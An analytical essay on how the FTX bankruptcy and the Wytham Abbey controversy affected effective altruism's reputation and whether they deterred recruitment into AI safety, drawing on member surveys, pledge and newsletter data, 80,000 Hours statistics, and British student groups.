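The bankruptcy of FTX, and the row over Wytham Abbey a few weeks later, also damaged effective altruism's reputation. This could have put off even students who never needed a grant from joining the movement or pursuing the careers it recommended. Members lost trust in their leaders, and several EA programmes shrank in 2023. Interest in AI safety grew over the same period and, judging by the figures, more people seem to have turned away from the EA name than from the field. Most of these figures are worldwide or American, and the British evidence comes mainly from a few student groups and organisations.

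### What members thought after the bankruptcy

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, runs the main survey of EA's members. Its 2022 survey was already open when FTX failed, so in December it worked with CEA to add questions about the crisis. According to Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, 1,312 people answered the added questions, including 300 who came back after completing the main survey.

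Respondents rated their satisfaction with the EA community out of ten, then tried to remember how satisfied they had been at the start of November. On average, the current rating was 0.54 points lower, though other estimates of the fall were as high as a full point. Of the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43 per cent had become less satisfied, 53 per cent had not changed and 4 per cent had become more satisfied. Two-thirds of those who had become less satisfied lowered their rating by one point.

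Members disagreed about whether half a point was a lot. One argued that people who rate a community three out of ten usually leave it and stop answering its surveys, so in practice averages on such scales run from about 7 to 9.5. Half a point is a fifth of that range.

Fifty-eight per cent of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's central organisations, and 55 per cent said it had given them concerns about the community and its norms. Only 25 per cent had new concerns about EA's principles. Thirty-one per cent had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders.

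The most important result for recruitment is that 38 per cent of respondents were less likely to associate themselves publicly with EA. Many newcomers meet the movement through a friend or a student organiser, and a member who stops mentioning it will bring in fewer people. However, respondents who more strongly favoured longtermist causes, which include AI risk, were less concerned and less likely to distance themselves, so the members closest to AI safety were among the least put off.

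The sample was not random. Committed members are more likely to complete a long survey, and people who had left in disgust in November probably did not answer. Rethink Priorities compared respondents by age, gender, race, engagement and preferred cause, but not by country. The survey also closed two months before Time reported that EA leaders had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried in 2018.

### The follow-up a year later

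Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 members between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Their average satisfaction was 6.77, slightly lower than the 6.99 reported just after the bankruptcy, although the two samples contained mostly different people.

The follow-up also showed that people's memories of their past satisfaction can be unreliable. The respondents whom Rethink Priorities could match to the earlier survey had given an average rating of 7.4 in late 2022, but a year later they remembered it as 6.9. This half-point difference is as large as the first survey's estimate of the effect of FTX, which also relied on memory. Rethink Priorities suspected that people were remembering a low point some weeks after the bankruptcy, when more information had come out. Satisfaction probably did fall, since ratings of current satisfaction in the 2022 survey also dropped day by day, but the size of the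 fall is uncertain.

Some 46 per cent of respondents wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, while 26 per cent disagreed. FTX was one of many complaints. Among the 304 people who explained their dissatisfaction, 13 per cent gave FTX as a very important reason, fewer than 1 per cent gave Wytham Abbey, and 16 per cent thought the movement focused too much on AI and the long-term future. People tend to mention recent events, so these answers may understate how much Wytham Abbey had mattered a year earlier.

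Respondents also reported what they had done differently:

| Change in behaviour | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting EA | 15% |
| Stopped using EA's online spaces | 7% |
| Permanently stopped promoting EA projects or ideas | 6% |
| Stopped attending EA events | 6% |
| Stopped working on any EA projects | 4% |
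| Stopped donating to EA projects | 3% |

About seven times as many people had stopped using the effective altruism name as had stopped doing the work. The survey probably understates how many people left, because those who had left were unlikely to see it. Among those who stayed, 39 per cent had become less engaged over the year and 29 per cent had become more engaged.

In the next full survey, in 2024, average satisfaction was 7.11, compared with 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Either opinion had recovered or some of the unhappiest members had left, and the averages do not show which.

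### What students and the public had heard

Most people outside the movement had no opinion of it for the scandal to damage. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed roughly 1,600 university students with no connection to EA. Only 233 had come across it. Of those, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried and another five referred to the scandal indirectly. Together, these 18 students made up 7.7 per cent of those who knew of EA and about 1 per cent of all the students surveyed.

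The survey asked students what they thought effective altruism meant and where they had heard of it. It was not designed to measure damage to EA's reputation, so a student who disliked the movement because of FTX could answer without mentioning the exchange. Asking directly about concerns would probably have revealed more students like this.

Surveys of the American public gave similar results. In February and March 2023, about 99 per cent of people who had heard of EA did not mention FTX, and their attitudes to EA were still positive. The small group who knew about both had attitudes to EA about 1.5 standard deviations lower, though this estimate is very uncertain. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person in this group was more negative than 93 per cent of those who knew only about EA. People in this group may already have been more critical, so FTX did not necessarily cause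 the whole difference.

CEA also surveyed organisers of university groups in May 2023 and found very little concern about FTX or about how students saw their groups. Organisers know their campuses well, but the survey would have missed anyone who had already stopped running a group.

These surveys reached very few of the people most sought for AI safety work. One forum member suggested studying machine-learning researchers, technology workers near San Francisco and academics at leading universities, groups that were much more likely to have followed the FTX story. A CEA employee who had compiled the survey results knew of no plans to do so.

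### Pledges and newsletter subscribers

Behaviour changed more than surveys of the public suggest. In October 2023 a forum member collected public data on EA's programmes and found that many had stopped growing or begun to shrink at about the time FTX failed.

| Measure, worldwide | Before the bankruptcy | After the bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| New Giving What We Can pledges | 2022 monthly rate | About 70% lower in 2023 |
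| EA Newsletter | Gained 289 subscribers a month | Lost 153 a month |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds | Grew every year from 2017 | About 20% fewer in September 2023 than a year earlier |
| Monthly users of the EA Forum | Up 143% in the year to October 2022 | No change in the year to August 2023 |

The fall in pledges is striking because pledgers promise at least a tenth of their income. A CEA analyst forecast a smaller fall of 44 per cent for 2023, probably because the analyst assumed that total pledges would grow at the previous year's rate for the rest of the year. If 63 per cent of a normal year's pledges come before the forecast date, a 70 per cent fall in those pledges and no fall afterwards would produce a 44 per cent fall for the year.

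Shorter trial pledges also declined. Giving What We Can counted 867 completed trial pledges that had begun in 2022 and 409 that had begun in 2023. Some pledges from 2023 may still have been running when the count was made, which would exaggerate the fall.

The newsletter lost about 1,400 subscribers in the nine months after FTX failed, a small loss compared with the roughly 8,400 it had gained in the previous 29 months. CEA advertised it mainly on the movement's introductory web page, where traffic had begun to fall in February 2022. Fewer people were seeing the invitation to subscribe, so the declines in page visits and subscribers are not fully independent evidence.

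Pledges have since recovered a good deal. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that new 10 per cent pledges grew by 24 per cent that year. Klijnstra (2026) puts the 2025 total at 1,080, which implies about 870 the year before. The 2025 total was still below that of the organisation's best year, which was roughly equal to its 2026 target of about 1,500.

These figures cover donors and readers, many of whom care most about global poverty or animal welfare. They are good evidence that the movement became less attractive, but weak evidence about who went into AI safety.

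### Visits and applications to 80,000 Hours

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours is a better guide, because it has long steered people towards work on AI. Its website visits, new newsletter subscribers, podcast listening and applications for advice all dipped in the first half of 2023 but recovered by the third quarter. An outreach worker there thought lower interest in EA after FTX was probably one important cause of the dip. She also noted that 80,000 Hours had spent very little on marketing in late 2022 and that the second half of 2022 had been unusually good.

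The dip disappears in the annual worldwide figures published by 80,000 Hours (2025):

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 3.5m | 2.8m | 4.6m | 6.0m | 6.6m |
| Newsletter subscribers at year end | 179,000 | 171,000 | 279,000 | 429,000 | 563,000 |
| Applications for advice | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Advice calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
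| Clicks on job vacancies | 147,000 | 222,000 | 432,000 | 781,000 | 962,000 |

Clicks on vacancies, the measure closest to a job search, rose by 81 per cent in 2023. Website visits had fallen by 18 per cent in 2021, well before either scandal, so a fall of that size can have other causes. Calls fell in 2024 even though applications rose, and 80,000 Hours has since accepted fewer applicants, cutting calls by about a fifth.

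### How the baseline changes the answer

The table compares the number of people who applied for advice in 2023, 7,949, with four possible estimates of how many would have applied without the scandals.

| Assumption about 2023 without the scandals | Expected applications | Actual number compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| No change from 2022 | 5,663 | 40% higher |
| The average yearly increase from 2020 to 2022 (2,377) | 8,040 | 1% lower |
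| The same increase as in 2022 (3,470) | 9,133 | 13% lower |
| The same percentage growth as in 2022 (158%) | 14,624 | 46% lower |

The same series can therefore show healthy growth or the loss of nearly half the applicants. Neither extreme is very plausible. The service had been growing quickly, and there was no reason to expect that growth to stop in 2023. But growth of 158 per cent a year could not last, since it would have brought in about 650,000 applications in 2027. The middle two estimates are more reasonable, and they suggest a loss of between almost nothing and an eighth of the expected total.

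Forum members had much the same disagreement about the wider figures. The outreach worker from 80,000 Hours thought the figures had returned to the levels of 2021 or early 2022, and called this historically normal growth for EA. The member who had collected them replied that fast growth usually slows gradually, whereas many of these measures had stopped growing abruptly or begun to fall. That is a good argument about the newsletter, which had grown steadily for more than two years, but a weaker one about measures that had surged in 2022, when the movement had plenty of money and MacAskill was promoting his book *What We Owe the Future*.

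### ChatGPT and advertising

ChatGPT came out 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Comparing recruitment in 2022 and 2023 therefore doesn't separate the effect of the scandal, which may have put people off, from the effect of ChatGPT, which made AI risk seem much more urgent.

Using figures up to August, the CEA analyst estimated that Google searches about existential risk from AI would rise by 269 per cent in 2023, after rising by 42 per cent in 2022. Searches for effective altruism would fall by 21 per cent, after rising by 186 per cent. Part of the 2022 rise in searches for effective altruism came from people reading about FTX, so some of the later fall happened because that news coverage ended. More people still searched for effective altruism than for AI risk.

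Another forum member compared this with a company whose shares stay flat while the rest of its industry rises by 35 per cent. Investors have clearly become less keen on that company than on its rivals. By this argument, a movement that had warned about AI for years should have grown quickly in 2023, so even a flat year was a sign of damage.

Advertising makes the figures still harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorship between the start of 2023 and mid-2025. Its total costs rose roughly in line with applications, and the cost per application was about $1,180 in 2022, $1,140 in 2023 and $1,100 in 2024. This is only a rough check, because those costs cover all its work, including the podcast and website. If the scandals had made people much harder to attract, the cost per application should have risen, unless ChatGPT was offsetting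 the effect.

Advertising also affects how many people 80,000 Hours reaches. According to its *Half-year update* (2026), website visits fell and its newsletter grew more slowly after it cut marketing in the second half of 2025. Without that context, the drop in visits could be mistaken for the effect of a new scandal.

### Renewed growth in 2025

CEA's programmes took longer to recover than 80,000 Hours. Zach and Oscar (2026), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, report that participation in most of them fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent. The number of people taking a first step, such as reading several pages of the website or attending an introductory event, rose from 47,000 to 58,000. Attendance at the main EA Global conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943.

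Some of this growth came from CEA holding nine of its smaller EA Summits instead of three and running a large new online event. The EA Forum has changed less, and the number of people logging in to it grew by only 1 per cent. Still, CEA could hardly have filled so many extra places if most potential newcomers had wanted to avoid it. Zach and Oscar also cite a survey from early 2025 in which people familiar with EA viewed it mostly favourably, much as they had the year before.

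The damage was easier to see when CEA tried to hire communications staff. It wanted seven by the end of 2025 and had three. Zach and Oscar thought that harm to the EA brand, "real and imagined", made some candidates nervous, though they also blamed a shortage of people with the right skills. One candidate had avoided applying for anything that would put EA on her CV. She changed her mind after reading an April Fools' post that made fun of members who called themselves "EA-adjacent".

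### Student groups and offices in Britain

In Oxford, AI safety had begun to separate from EA before either scandal. In January 2022, students there founded a technical AI safety group within an AI society rather than the EA group. In *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, the founders reported that the new group reached far more technical students than earlier events for people interested in EA or longtermism. They found it "surprisingly easy" to interest people in AI safety without mentioning EA or longtermism.

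Their nine talks drew between 24 and 73 people each, and on average 69 per cent of the audience had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Another 65 people signed up for a course on AI safety. At least two students who had never heard of AI safety or EA before that spring went on to a machine-learning training programme run by Redwood Research, a Californian AI safety organisation. The numbers are small, and the founders later said they no longer agreed with everything in their account, but they had a practical reason to avoid the EA label that was unrelated to FTX.

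Although a student could join the group without hearing the words "effective altruism", EA's main funder was helping to pay for it. Open Philanthropy gave £10,540 to the OxAI Safety Hub, apparently the same group, from its programme for growing the EA community.

In the summer of 2024 the AI society's safety and governance team became an independent organisation, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). It said that Oxford would benefit from a group devoted to AI safety. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub describes itself as a place for people who want advanced AI to be safe. Neither group mentions the scandals in its stated purpose, so it would be a guess to say that they chose their names because of FTX.

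Some people still came to AI safety by the older route, through EA. A committee member profiled in OAISI's *Current members* discovered AI safety through the EA community at Cambridge, then took a research fellowship and moved to Oxford for a master's degree. OAISI has existed only since 2024, so this student was probably at Cambridge during or after the scandals.

London also gained an AI safety centre, the London Initiative for Safe AI, which opened in September 2023, ten months after the bankruptcy. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who run it, list Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, among the organisations in its office. Another was BlueDot Impact, which was then still part of EV. Its staff therefore worked for a charity under investigation, but visitors to the office met them as part of an AI safety centre.

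CEA's London conference allows one of the few direct British comparisons before and after FTX collapsed. Attendance rose between 2022 and 2023, and attendees were about as likely to recommend it as before. CEA chooses who attends and the venues differed in size, so application numbers would be better evidence. CEA did not publish them, but Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had heard by April 2023 that applications to EA conferences did not seem to have fallen.

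There are no comparable British figures for student groups. In the Netherlands, the number of students completing introductory EA courses fell by 27 per cent, from about 291 in 2022 to 212 in 2023. Dutch organisers reported much less interest in EA but a lot of interest in AI safety.

In his review of Wytham Abbey, Max Daniel mentioned organisations that avoided the house or the EA name, but he did not identify them or say how many worked on AI.

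### Press coverage of the government's advisers

The EA label also became a problem for people working in government. In its first progress report, the government's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as "a start-up inside government". On 30 October, just before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported that some of the taskforce's members followed effective altruism.

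The article came from an investigation by The Citizens, a campaign group. Its report called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" and treated links to EA as a concern alongside links to technology companies (The Citizens, 2023). A researcher reading this could reasonably conclude that an EA conference or grant on her CV might embarrass an employer.

There is no public evidence that anyone lost a job or decided not to apply for one because of the coverage. If The Citizens were right about the taskforce members' backgrounds, the government had appointed several people with EA connections within a year of the FTX bankruptcy. The taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, kept hiring. The coverage gave people in government little reason to leave AI safety, though it did give them a reason to keep quiet about EA.

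### Whether people left the field or only the label

Some members feared that the scandals had driven able people away from AI safety altogether. If so, AI courses and job searches should have suffered along with EA's own programmes, and people worried about AI should have been at least as disillusioned as everyone else. If people had instead rejected the EA label but still cared about AI, EA programmes should have shrunk while AI safety grew, with many of the same people continuing their work under other labels.

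The second account fits more of the figures. Pledges and newsletter subscriptions fell while searches about AI risk rose, and Dutch students showed a similar shift. Members were much more likely to stop using the term "EA" than to stop working on EA projects, and those who favoured longtermist causes were less troubled by FTX. Applications to 80,000 Hours fell for only about six months.

The scandals may not have caused the whole move away from the label. Students at Oxford had found a better way to recruit technical people ten months before FTX failed. 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AI in 2025 because it thought very capable systems might arrive soon. EA Funds has since announced that it is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. Much of this would probably have happened anyway as people began to take AI seriously without a philosophical introduction.

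The scandals could have reduced recruitment to AI safety even though the field grew. Suppose that 1,000 people would normally start exploring the field in a year, and ChatGPT doubles that to 2,000. If the scandals then put off a fifth of them, 1,600 remain. Anyone counting newcomers would see 60 per cent growth and might conclude that the scandals had done no harm, although 400 people had stayed away. To detect such a loss, a researcher would need to compare similar groups of students who had all seen the news about AI but differed in whether they associated the field with EA. Nobody appears to have done this.

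The figures also don't measure ability. 80,000 Hours found in 2025 that its advertising was not attracting especially promising people as cheaply as it had hoped, so some of the extra applications may have been less valuable than the ones it lost. These surveys would also miss a gifted machine-learning researcher who read about FTX and decided to work on something else, and a few dozen such people could matter more to a small field than thousands of newsletter subscribers.
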